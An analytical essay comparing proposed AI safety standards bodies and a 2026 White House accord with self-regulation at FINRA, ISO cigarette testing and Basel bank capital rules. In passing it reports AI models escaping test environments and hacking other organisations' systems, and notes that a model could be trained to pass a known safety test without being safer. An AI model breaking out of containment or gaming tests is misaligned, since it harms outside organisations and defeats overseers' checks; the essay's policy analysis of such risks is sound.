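Supervision doesn't guarantee good enforcement. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board reported that FINRA staff had missed warnings about Allen Stanford, who was running a huge investment fraud.

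### A federal agency instead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a government regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the day it starts work. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* contrasts this with Hassabis's plan and with one from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wants an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies. All three agree that someone outside the developer should test frontier models before the public can use them.

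The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis, who argued that the body would need a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to hire "world-class technical talent" and pay for computing. The small budget of CAISI, NIST's testing centre, supports his concern about funding. But industry can pay for a regulator without running it. The US Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees to review their products, and its officials still make the decisions.

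The better argument for Hassabis's version is that a government can misuse the power to stop releases, for instance against a company the President dislikes. A board with an independent majority would offer some protection against this. Amodei's version is better if developers resist testing, because the agency could compel them at once, while Hassabis's body would rely on their cooperation until the government made testing compulsory.

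### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were working on their own AI safety standards body. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and credited the idea to Hassabis.

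By then the plan no longer included federal oversight, a central part of Hassabis's model. The three companies had originally wanted it, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies decided to go ahead without the government, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

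The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

| Proposal | Government's role | Participation | If a model fails its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | Oversees it | Voluntary, perhaps compulsory later | No US release, once testing is compulsory |
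| Amodei's agency | Runs it | Compulsory | The agency can block the release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None | Not announced | Not announced |

The comparison with FINRA is misleading for this version, because the SEC's control over FINRA's rules keeps brokers from simply regulating themselves. Competitors also take a legal risk when they act together without a supervisor. They can write safety standards jointly, but if three of the largest developers agreed to delay their releases, a court could treat that as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

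Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the body. If the report is right, a member of the Frontier Model Forum lobbied the President against a project of three other members. The timing is consistent with his advice having affected the draft order, but the administration was already divided. It had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", while officials privately conceded that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. Zuckerberg's advice is also hard to interpret without knowing his reasons, because a company could give it out of opposition to testing in general or only to being tested by its rivals.

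Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the second complaint on 13 September, when he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who writes the rules, who can take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with the three companies, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the question of who can take part deserves an answer before the Authority starts certifying anyone.

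The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Whether it had launched by early December is unconfirmed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information reported the plan for the Authority, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, founding or early members of the Forum, did not sign.

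The accord calls for four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
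- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The fourth layer is a sensible response to a known problem. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports to an independent board committee is more likely to be heard than an employee who reports to an executive eager to launch.

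But the government announced no way to enforce the promises, as Duball notes, and Trump called them "morally binding". Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read Sacks's comment as a declaration of mission accomplished. The accord's text mentions that laws may eventually follow, but the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

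The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
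| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the list, companies should announce the plan for their controls but do not have to publish their minimum standards. Lawyers have already advised companies to be careful about public commitments, so some may publish very little unless the White House asks for more.

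### Who is writing the minimum standards

The White House and the six companies do not appear to have named the people drafting the standards, or any law firm, auditor or trade association helping them. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests each company is writing its own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could later write a common text.

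Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton also chairs the White House's AI task force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and gave no sign then of planning new rules. The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the minimum standards are due.

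Federal lobbying law covers both Clayton and Cairncross as officials, so a hired lobbyist who privately asks either of them to soften a standard makes a lobbying contact. Lobbying reports for October to December are due on 20 January and may show which firms lobbied these officials' offices on AI. Chief executives rarely spend enough time lobbying to count as lobbyists under the law, so their in-person conversations with the President usually aren't reported under their names.

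Leaving each company to write its own standards would limit what an outside audit can show. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Suppose two developers each write their own standard to prevent this. The first has staff disconnect the test machines from the internet and a second team confirm the disconnection before every test. The second has staff review connection logs once a month. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies' controls work as designed, even though a model at the second company could spend weeks inside another organisation's network before anyone noticed.

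### The auditors make their case

Audit firms have asked for rules on who may audit AI developers. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its controls, then audit them and issue a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of auditors' work, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

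Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules. Federal News Network introduced his article, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by arguing that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

These requests would strengthen the accord and also help the firms that make them. An accreditation requirement, for example, could favour established audit firms over small research groups that know more about testing a model for biological risks. Desai acknowledges that audits need the skills of both. The firms' articles are public, so if rules on conflicts of interest appear in January, readers can compare them with the firms' requests. It would still be hard to attribute the rules to one firm, because several people have made the same obvious point.

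The accounting profession has also begun to supply its own criteria. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that runs a certification scheme for AI agents, have announced a joint product. It combines a standard audit of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Neither organisation is known to have a role in the accord, but a developer that needs an auditor by 31 December may well choose a product that already exists. A private scheme could therefore become the usual test without the government selecting it.

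The Standards Authority could add another layer of industry control. If it launches as planned, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would write their own controls, hire the auditors who check them and run the body that certifies those auditors. An independent board could make this arrangement more credible, but the companies have not committed to one for the Authority.

### Speed, rivals and the role of government

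Speed is an advantage of self-regulation. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while Europe's standards committee missed its 2025 target. Congress is slower still. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI, and that consensus on new ones was elusive. But the signatories moved quickly partly by postponing hard questions, such as what level of risk is acceptable and how to define an independent auditor.

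The companies' expertise is a weaker argument for self-regulation than it was when few outsiders could test a frontier model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. Outside testers still need developers to give them access to unreleased models.

The effect on rivals depends on which models a standards body defines as frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, but a start-up or an open-source project may not. Hassabis's proposal would exempt most small developers because it covers only frontier models. But the body would regularly update the benchmarks that define the category, so its board could bring in a fast-growing competitor or leave one out. Hassabis also expects the "frontier" label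 to carry prestige, which would give members a marketing advantage over companies the body doesn't test.

In September 2026, several critics outside the companies called for government to set the rules. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. A week before the accord, 21 countries and the EU asked for international oversight of the most advanced models, Stan reported. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough.

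Companies could still influence standards drafted by the government, but outsiders might see more of what changed, as they did with NIST's published drafts on misuse. If the six signatories each write their minimum standards in private, a company could remove a strict requirement before January and nobody outside it would know the requirement had existed. The White House could fix part of this without new legislation by asking the companies to publish their standards and name everyone they paid to help write them.

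## Cigarette tests at the International Organization for Standardization

In the 1990s, American lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal papers that show how they worked on ISO's cigarette standards, whereas AI companies' internal standards are closed to outsiders. Bialous and Yach (2001), in *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, searched those papers for ISO and for the Cooperation Centre for Scientific Research Relative to Tobacco (CORESTA). CORESTA began in 1955 as a research organisation of the industry's chemists. Tobacco multinationals and state monopolies dominate its membership. ISO's tobacco committee, Technical Committee 126 (TC 126), relied on CORESTA for methods of measuring tar and nicotine.

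Bialous and Yach worked for the World Health Organization's Tobacco Free Initiative, so they were not neutral. But most of their evidence comes from messages between company employees who did not expect outsiders to read them.

### How the committee came to rely on CORESTA

The official test came from both a regulator and the industry. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a smoking-machine method in 1967, and CORESTA published a similar one in 1969, a year after ISO set up TC 126. Given these dates, the FTC's method is unlikely to have come from CORESTA, although Bialous and Yach trace it there too. Countries then used slightly different versions, whose tar results could differ by about 10%. ISO settled on a common method in 1991, after CORESTA had spent years comparing results between laboratories.

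By then the two bodies had a fixed division of labour. CORESTA did the research, tested each method in several laboratories and submitted it to TC 126 for conversion into an international standard. When someone else proposed a standard that needed research, TC 126 almost always sent the research to CORESTA. In one case, TC 126 made only editorial changes to a method for measuring nicotine in air, and the approved version was technically the same as CORESTA's own method.

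In a letter from the early 1990s, a Philip Morris employee described CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and TC 126 as about 80% industry. He advised doing the technical work at CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. Employees sometimes exaggerate their influence, but attendance at TC 126's 1995 meeting is consistent with the letter. Of the 52 attendees, only seven said they represented their national standards body, and two more came from the secretariat.

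ISO had practical reasons to accept this arrangement. Few organisations other than tobacco companies owned smoking machines or would pay to run thousands of cigarettes through them, and health groups had largely stayed away from the committee. Some outsiders tried to take part. Before a 1996 meeting, the British standards body submitted its own proposals, and CORESTA's minutes record that government laboratories were "eager to have their say". CORESTA responded by developing methods internally and inviting outside laboratories later to help validate them.

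### Associations, consultants and lawyers

CORESTA called itself a scientific body, but it acted much like a lobbying intermediary by turning its members' preferences into a single technical proposal. Some members worried that it would lose scientific credibility if it became too political.

Trade associations played a smaller visible part. The chair of TC 126 was a former Imperial Tobacco employee credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter. The Tobacco Manufacturers' Association listed him as an industry consultant. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that the association chose any of the test's settings. ISO now lists two trade associations, for smoking tobacco and rolling papers, among TC 126's liaison organisations. CORESTA, the World Health Organization (WHO) and an alliance of tobacco control groups have the same status.

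CORESTA also hired a consultant who had been secretary of a joint group of WHO and the UN's food agency. An industry document described him as valuable because he could access WHO's files, "even the classified ones". His subject was pesticide residues, so his hiring does not explain the tar method. Bialous and Yach do not identify a law firm that helped draft the tests.

### What the machine does

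A technician puts a cigarette in a holder, lights it and starts a pump. Once a minute, the pump draws a two-second, 35 ml puff, until the cigarette has burned down to a marked line. The smoke passes through a filter pad. The laboratory weighs what the pad has caught and subtracts the water and nicotine to get the amount of tar.

Most filters have a ring of tiny ventilation holes. The ISO machine leaves them open, so each puff contains fresh air as well as smoke. Smokers tend to cover the holes with their lips or fingers, and they take larger and more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they want.

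Health Canada's intense method, published in 1999, changes three settings to allow for this. ISO (2014) compared it with the ordinary method.

| Setting | ISO method | Canadian intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time from one puff to the next | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes | Open | Completely blocked |
| Volume drawn per minute | 35 × 1 = 35 ml | 55 × 2 = 110 ml |

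The intense method therefore draws about 3.1 times as much per minute, but the increase in what passes through the tobacco is larger for a cigarette with many holes. One brand in ISO's study, L&M One, had a nominal tar yield of 1 mg and 76% ventilation, the share of each puff that was air from the holes. Under the ordinary method, only 8.4 ml a minute came through the tobacco. Under the intense method, which blocks the holes, all 110 ml did, or 13 times as much. For a 10 mg brand with 22% ventilation, the volume rose from 27.3 ml to 110 ml, about fourfold. The tar from a whole cigarette doesn't rise in exactly these proportions, because a cigarette burns down sooner when the machine puffs harder.

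### Repeatable and misleading

A measurement is repeatable if the same test on the same product keeps giving nearly the same result. The ISO method was repeatable enough for laboratories in different countries to check each other's figures. But repeatability shows only that the machine behaves consistently. Because the machine never covers the filter's ventilation holes, its results don't show what happens when a smoker does.

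Manufacturers could lower a cigarette's official tar figure by adding holes to the filter, but a smoker who covered the holes still got most of the tar. They sold cigarettes with low figures as "light" or "mild", which suggested a health benefit that, according to Bialous and Yach, did not exist. AI developers could similarly train a model to pass a known safety test without making it safer in use.

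A dispute over British American Tobacco's Barclay brand shows that cigarette companies knew by the 1980s that the standard test could understate how much tar smokers inhaled. Barclay's filter had air channels that a smoker's lips easily blocked. The company advertised 1 mg of tar, but the cigarette delivered 5 mg when the channels were blocked. Philip Morris complained that the standard test did not suit this filter. British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes delivered more tar to people than to the test machine, and that Barclay's larger gap did not justify treating it differently.

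The companies argued about this at ISO meetings in 1985, 1986 and 1988. Under a 1989 settlement, CORESTA would develop a new test for channel filters without changing the results for conventional ones, and Philip Morris would drop its litigation. The settlement addressed a competitor's advantage but not the general problem.

### Meeting a legal limit by changing the test

Governments gave the machine's figures legal force. A 1990 European directive limited tar to 15 mg per cigarette. The current directive, from 2014, limits tar to 10 mg, nicotine to 1 mg and carbon monoxide to 10 mg, and names the ISO standards that laboratories must use to measure them.

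The best evidence of influence on the text of the standard concerns the 15 mg limit. In a 1993 memo, a Philip Morris manager recalled that the company had expected the limit since 1988 and had decided to harmonise the national tests. A team covering 23 markets worked on this for three years. The resulting ISO method lowered readings by about 1 mg for a cigarette near the limit. Readings for European Marlboros fell from about 15.5 mg to 14.5 mg, though the manager noted that "no product change ever took place".

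The memo records a motive, a campaign and a change that benefited the company. There was also an innocent reason to harmonise the tests, since a cigarette should not pass in one country and fail in another because the two tests leave butts of different lengths. Both reasons probably influenced the change. The gain of 1 mg was small compared with the effect of leaving the holes open, which the new method still did.

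Another Philip Morris document explains why the company liked to work through international bodies. National officials might argue, but they often accepted a "precooked" solution unchanged when it came from a credible international organisation.

### The defence that the test only compares products

Defenders of the method say its purpose was to rank cigarettes under identical conditions. The FTC said in 1967 that its test did not measure what any human smoker inhaled. People smoke differently, so no single setting can represent them all, but a laboratory needs fixed settings to compare cigarettes. In *Comparison of WHO SOPs, CORESTA CRMs and ISO Standards* (2017), staff of Imperial Brands companies cite the need for harmonised methods as a key reason CORESTA began developing its own.

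This is a good defence of having a standard machine but a less convincing one of the rankings, because the holes distort the results for some brands far more than for others. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 brands with the intense method and reported the results in *Meetresultaten van TNCO* (2018). The median brand gave 3.1 times its official tar figure. Marlboro Red, officially a 10 mg cigarette, gave 24.5 mg. Marlboro Prime, officially 1 mg, gave 26.1 mg, so a smoker who switched from Red to Prime to cut down on tar could have got slightly more.

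The institute tested all the filter cigarettes on the Dutch market again in 2023, for RIVM's *Wat krijgt een sigarettenroker binnen?*. This time Prime measured lower than Red, at 17 mg against 28 mg, but the difference was far less than tenfold. Other brands still ranked in the reverse order of their official figures. Karelia S crème, officially 3 mg, gave 30 mg, and Gauloises Brunes, officially 10 mg, gave 17 mg.

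ISO's *Cigarettes — Routine analytical cigarette smoking machine* (2018) warns that presenting differences between machine results as differences in exposure or risk is "a misuse of testing using ISO standards". By that definition, the industry that supplied the method had misused it for decades. Legislators came close to the same mistake when they presented limits on machine readings as protection for health.

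### A second method, slowly

Health officials criticized the labels and the test separately, and the labels changed first. A WHO meeting in Oslo in 2000 recommended banning words such as "light" and removing the machine's figures from packs. The EU banned the words from 2003 and the United States from 2010. The FTC withdrew its support for the test in 2008, and the EU took the figures off packs in 2016.

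TC 126 began work on an intense method in 2007, after a proposal from the British standards body. Twenty of the committee's 26 members voted for a new working group, on condition that the group present no draft until it had considered a future WHO method. In 2008 the countries in WHO's tobacco treaty asked for validated test methods within five years.

WHO published its own method, *Standard operating procedure for intense smoking of cigarettes*, in April 2012. It uses the Canadian settings and requires laboratories to seal the holes with tape or a special holder. Otherwise it follows ISO's standards for the machine and for preparing the cigarettes, which suggests that much of the industry's laboratory work was sound. WHO (2020) still argues that tobacco companies should have no part in developing such tests, because they also design the products.

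The ISO group meanwhile commissioned a review of how people smoke, published as ISO (2013), and a trial of both methods in 35 laboratories. Tobacco companies and their suppliers ran most of the laboratories, though a few belonged to governments. The laboratories reported their results between July and September 2010, and ISO published them in November 2014. ISO adopted a standard for intense smoking in October 2018, eleven years after the working group began and nineteen years after Canada published its method.

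The condition about WHO explains some of the delay before 2012 but not the six years afterwards. Industry members had a motive to go slowly, because an intense test would produce embarrassing numbers. Without the group's minutes it is impossible to say whether they did, and most of the companies' released papers are too old to help.

WHO's text includes almost the same warning about misuse as ISO's. The warning also applies to the intense method, which removes one way to cheat by blocking the holes but still doesn't measure disease. Brands look more alike under the intense method. In RIVM's 2023 tests, its results ranged from 16 mg to 31 mg of tar, while the official figures started at 1 mg.

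### The law stays with the old test

ISO's new standard did not replace the old one, which EU law still names. In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation asked the country's product safety authority to take filter cigarettes off the market, arguing that they exceeded the limits when people smoked them as intended. The authority refused because the directive allowed only the ISO method.

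The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which held that the tobacco industry's part in setting the standards at ISO did not by itself make the law invalid (*Filter cigarettes*, 2022). But it held that standards the EU had not published in its Official Journal did not bind the general public. A Rotterdam court then ruled for the foundation, finding that the ISO method took too little account of blocked filters.

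The foundation's opponents in the appeal included Philip Morris, Japan Tobacco, British American Tobacco and the Dutch manufacturers' trade association (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The product safety authority and the health ministry also appealed. Yet in July 2023, a month after the appeal hearing, the government told parliament that the tobacco industry had developed the prescribed method and that another method was much more realistic (Tweede Kamer, *Tabaksbeleid*, 2023).

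In April 2026 the EU court ruled that people must have free access to standards that a health law relies on, and that the EU must pay for that access. Because the foundation had had access to the ISO standards, it could not rely on a different test (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026)). On 13 October the highest Dutch court for such cases overturned the Rotterdam ruling in a final decision, according to Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*. Neither judgment found that the ISO method reflects how people smoke.

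The European Commission can change the method, and the campaign site TabakNee called on it to do so in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*. The EU would also have to change the limits, or it would in effect ban cigarettes, because no brand met the tar or carbon monoxide limit under the intense method in RIVM's 2023 tests. ISO marked its older smoking-machine standard for revision in June 2026, but a revision that keeps the filter holes open would not fix the main problem.

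## Bank capital rules and the banks' own risk models

Under the Basel II accord of 2004, large banks could use their own computer models to estimate how risky their loans were, and those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. By contrast, although tobacco companies helped write the test for cigarettes, a laboratory still had to run each brand through a machine.

Capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, absorbs a bank's losses. A bank that funds 100 million of loans with 92 million of deposits and 8 million of capital can lose 8 million before its depositors are at risk. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital because shareholders' money costs them more than borrowed money. Interest on debt is tax-deductible, and lenders charge a bank less if they expect the government to rescue it.

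The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international minimum for bank capital. Its members are senior officials from central banks and bank supervisors, according to Germany's central bank (Bundesbank 2018). Until 2009 they came almost entirely from rich countries. Each country decides whether to adopt the Committee's rules, but no agency can overrule the Committee the way the SEC can overrule FINRA.

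### From fixed weights to models

The first accord, Basel I (1988), required capital worth 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the share of an asset's value that counts towards the total. Most government bonds had a weight of 0%, so they needed no capital, and corporate loans had a weight of 100%.

These weights were easy to check but crude. A loan to a sound company needed as much capital as a customer's overdraft, so a bank could switch to riskier, higher-interest lending without holding more capital. In September 1998 the Committee announced a review. It wanted a new accord that would cover more kinds of risk, treat banks equally and at least maintain the overall level of capital.

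Basel II let a large bank use its own model, with supervisors' approval, to estimate each borrower's chance of default, the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. A Basel Committee formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement. Smaller banks used a standardised approach, with risk weights linked to agencies' credit ratings.

Suppose a bank lends 100 million to a company. With a risk weight of 100%, the bank needs 8% of 100 million, or 8 million, in capital. If its own model supports a weight of 35%, it needs 8% of 35 million, or 2.8 million, and can use the other 5.2 million to support more lending. The company may really be that safe, but the bank has a financial incentive to conclude that it is.

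### What the large banks asked for

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association founded in 1983, represents large international banks. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) describes the IIF's unusually close ties to the Basel Committee. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee from 1977 to 1988, co-founded the IIF. In March 1995 a later chair, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to start confidential talks between banks and supervisors. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee during most of the work on Basel II, was a close friend of Dallara's.

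The IIF's first success was on market risk, the danger that prices move against a bank's trades. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard charge for it. The IIF wanted banks to use their own "value-at-risk" models, which estimate a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 100. When the Committee tested such models, they produced widely differing capital charges for the same set of trades. The Committee still endorsed the models in April 1995, a month after Dallara and Padoa-Schioppa agreed to talk.

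In November 1997 the IIF asked for similar treatment of loans. Economists at the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve were sceptical, and the Committee's first paper on Basel II, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. In 2000 the IIF published a report defending the models, and the Committee's working group began working informally with the IIF on including them. The second draft, in 2001, set out the method in detail. The IIF welcomed this as one of seven areas where the Committee had already adopted the IIF's recommendations.

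Small banks and developing countries mostly learned of the plan from that draft. They complained that only large banks could afford the models, which would give those banks an advantage over everyone else. Christopher Cole, of an American community bankers' association, told Lall that by then the approach was "already set in stone". The Committee made only minor changes to it before 2004.

The case for influence is strong by the test of a recorded request, a later change and a check for other explanations. The Committee moved from doubt to detailed rules while working with the association that had asked for them. But the IIF was right that Basel I's weights were crude, and regulators looking for something better might have turned to models anyway. The lobbying explains the speed and shape of the change better than it explains why the Committee wanted a change.

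Other associations lobbied over narrower clauses. The European Securitisation Forum represented banks that bundled loans and sold slices of the bundle to investors. In 1999 the Committee proposed a 20% weight for the top-rated slices. The Forum called the weights for banks with models "excessive", the IIF supported it, and the Committee cut the weight for those banks to 7% by 2004. A bank with a model then needed 560,000 of capital for 100 million of these slices, while a bank on the standardised approach still needed 1.6 million.

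### Lall's case for capture

Lall concludes that large banks captured the process, and explains this mainly by timing. The banks knew the Committee's plans first, so they could make proposals before anyone else. Regulators and banks then spent years developing those proposals, which made it hard to start again. In *Timing as a source of regulatory influence*, Lall adds that technical complexity gives regulators a reason to keep close contact with the few people who understand the subject, many of whom work for large banks.

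Lall's best evidence that the result weakened the rules comes from official impact studies. US regulators estimated that minimum capital requirements would fall by an average of 15.5% for banks using the advanced models. The Committee's study, published in 2006, found reductions of up to 26.7% for such banks and an increase of 1.7% for banks on the standardised approach. Lall contrasts these figures with the Committee's promises to maintain capital levels and treat banks equally.

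The figures are forecasts, and "up to" marks the largest reduction rather than a typical one. A fall in capital also does not prove capture, since a better measure of risk should lower the requirement for a bank with safe loans. But a large average fall is hard to reconcile with the Committee's first objective.

### Young's objection

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied the same negotiations. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but finds that this access did not always give them influence. When lobbyists did have influence, they sometimes made the rules stricter. This can happen when banks disagree, because a bank may gain from a strict rule that mainly affects its rivals.

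Lall and Young used similar kinds of evidence. Lall relied on the Committee's papers, press reports, comment letters from banks and central banks, and interviews with regulators and lobbyists, including McDonough and Cooke. Young used extensive archives and interviews with people who took part. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), combines close reading of the record with statistical comparison. It covers international lobbying campaigns as well as campaigns in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He found that conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, and that no single condition guaranteed success.

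Lall and Young differ mainly because they asked different questions. Lall asked why Basel II had missed its aims. The industry got what it wanted on all four provisions listed in his summary of the accord. His approach is useful for explaining those provisions, but not for estimating how often lobbying works. Young compared campaigns, including those that failed. Counting campaigns also has a weakness, because the IIF could lose many small arguments and still gain far more than it lost by winning the one over internal models.

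Both accounts can therefore be largely right. Lall is more convincing on how internal models got into Basel II, and Young on whether "capture" describes the whole accord.

A later study, *The political economy of financial regulation*, used leaked records of the Committee's votes on Basel II and III. It found that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. This suggests that banks had influence through national regulators as well as through the IIF, although a regulator and a bank may simply agree on what suits their country.

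### What the 2008 crisis revealed

The financial crisis showed that some banks with respectable capital ratios held very little capital. Lall cites the economist Martin Hellwig's finding that large banks could report capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets when their equity was only 2% of total assets, which implies an average risk weight of 20%. A fall of just over 2% in the value of such a bank's assets would have wiped out its equity.

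The highly rated slices of bundled loans, for which Basel II required very little capital, caused some of the largest losses. Value-at-risk models also performed badly, although regulators had been warned. Bankers Trust, an American bank, used a model to estimate a daily loss that it should have exceeded on only one day in 100, or less than once a quarter. During the Russian debt crisis of 1998, it exceeded that loss on five days in a single quarter.

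The crisis is weaker evidence against Basel II's models for ordinary loans. Countries had not fully implemented Basel II when the crisis began in 2007, and many of the bad investments were made under Basel I, whose fixed risk weights had given banks a reason to move loans off their books.

The Committee's first response, Basel III (2010), raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The IIF had warned that a two-percentage-point increase would cut economic output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. The Committee and another international body put the loss at 0.38%. Lall considers the final increase far too small and attributes that to the banks. Commain (2022), who studied European financial firms' lobbying on the reform, points out that Basel III also introduced demanding rules that the industry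 had strongly opposed.

Banks kept their internal risk models in 2010. The Institute of International Finance (IIF) had asked in July 2009 for any reform to stay within Basel II's approach. American community banks and credit unions objected in April 2010, too late to change the outcome.

### The output floor

On 7 December 2017 the Committee's oversight body agreed to limit how far banks' own models could lower their capital requirements. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. According to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), banks must also publish the standardised figure so investors can see how much difference the models make.

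If the earlier loan of 100 million is the bank's whole portfolio, the standardised weight of 100% puts the floor at 72.5 million. The model's figure of 35 million is below that, so the bank must use 72.5 million. At 8%, it needs 5.8 million of capital, 3 million more than under the model alone and 2.2 million less than under the standardised approach.

In practice the floor applies to the bank's total, so a high model weight on one loan can offset a low weight on another. Suppose the bank makes a second loan of 100 million, with a model weight of 110%. The model's total is 35 + 110 = 145 million, and the floor is 72.5% of 200 million, also 145 million. The floor therefore doesn't raise the requirement, and the first loan still needs only 2.8 million in capital.

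The floor limits the damage from a model that is too optimistic, though it doesn't make the model more accurate. But once the floor determines a bank's requirement, replacing a fairly safe loan with a very safe one may not reduce the capital the bank must hold, which brings back some of Basel I's problem. An AI regulator could take a similar approach by letting developers use their own tests but limiting how far the results could depart from those of a common test. The regulator would first need a common test that developers couldn't easily game.

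The banks opposed the output floor. The IIF (2016) accepted that all models are imperfect but called them "the best available option" for estimating risk, and supported common assumptions for them. In December 2016 the European Banking Federation's *Finalisation of Basel III without output floors* (2016) called for the rules to be completed without a floor. The associations lost on this main point when the Committee adopted one a year later.

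Banks may have done better on the details. The Dutch bank ING thought the package was milder than banks had first feared, with the output floor due to start at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% only in 2027. BaFin's *Basel III global framework* reports that the compromise included many of the German authorities' positions. Neither source shows that a letter from a bank led to the 72.5% figure.

The floor is a problem for Lall's theory, which predicts that early decisions become very hard to reverse. Lall wrote before the Committee agreed on the floor. Banks kept their models, as he would expect, but they lost a good part of the benefit thirteen years after winning it.

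### The American rules

The United States already had a stricter floor. Since 2011 its largest banks have had to calculate their capital with both their own models and the standardised approach, and meet the stricter of the two requirements. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) traces this to the Collins Amendment, which Congress passed after the crisis. The amendment fits Lall's argument that early access to regulators matters less when legislators take a real part in the decision.

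In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version of the remaining Basel III rules that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16%. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the increase to 9% for the largest banks. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new one. On its own it would raise the largest banks' requirements by 1.4%, but together with other planned changes it would lower them by 4.8%, according to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026).

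The regulators attribute some of the changes, such as a narrower definition of a loan in default, to comments they received. Lobbying is a less certain explanation for the overall reversal, because pension funds and investment companies had also criticised the 2023 plan and a new administration had since put different people in charge. Michael Barr, who led the work on the 2023 proposal, cast the only vote against the new one at the Federal Reserve.

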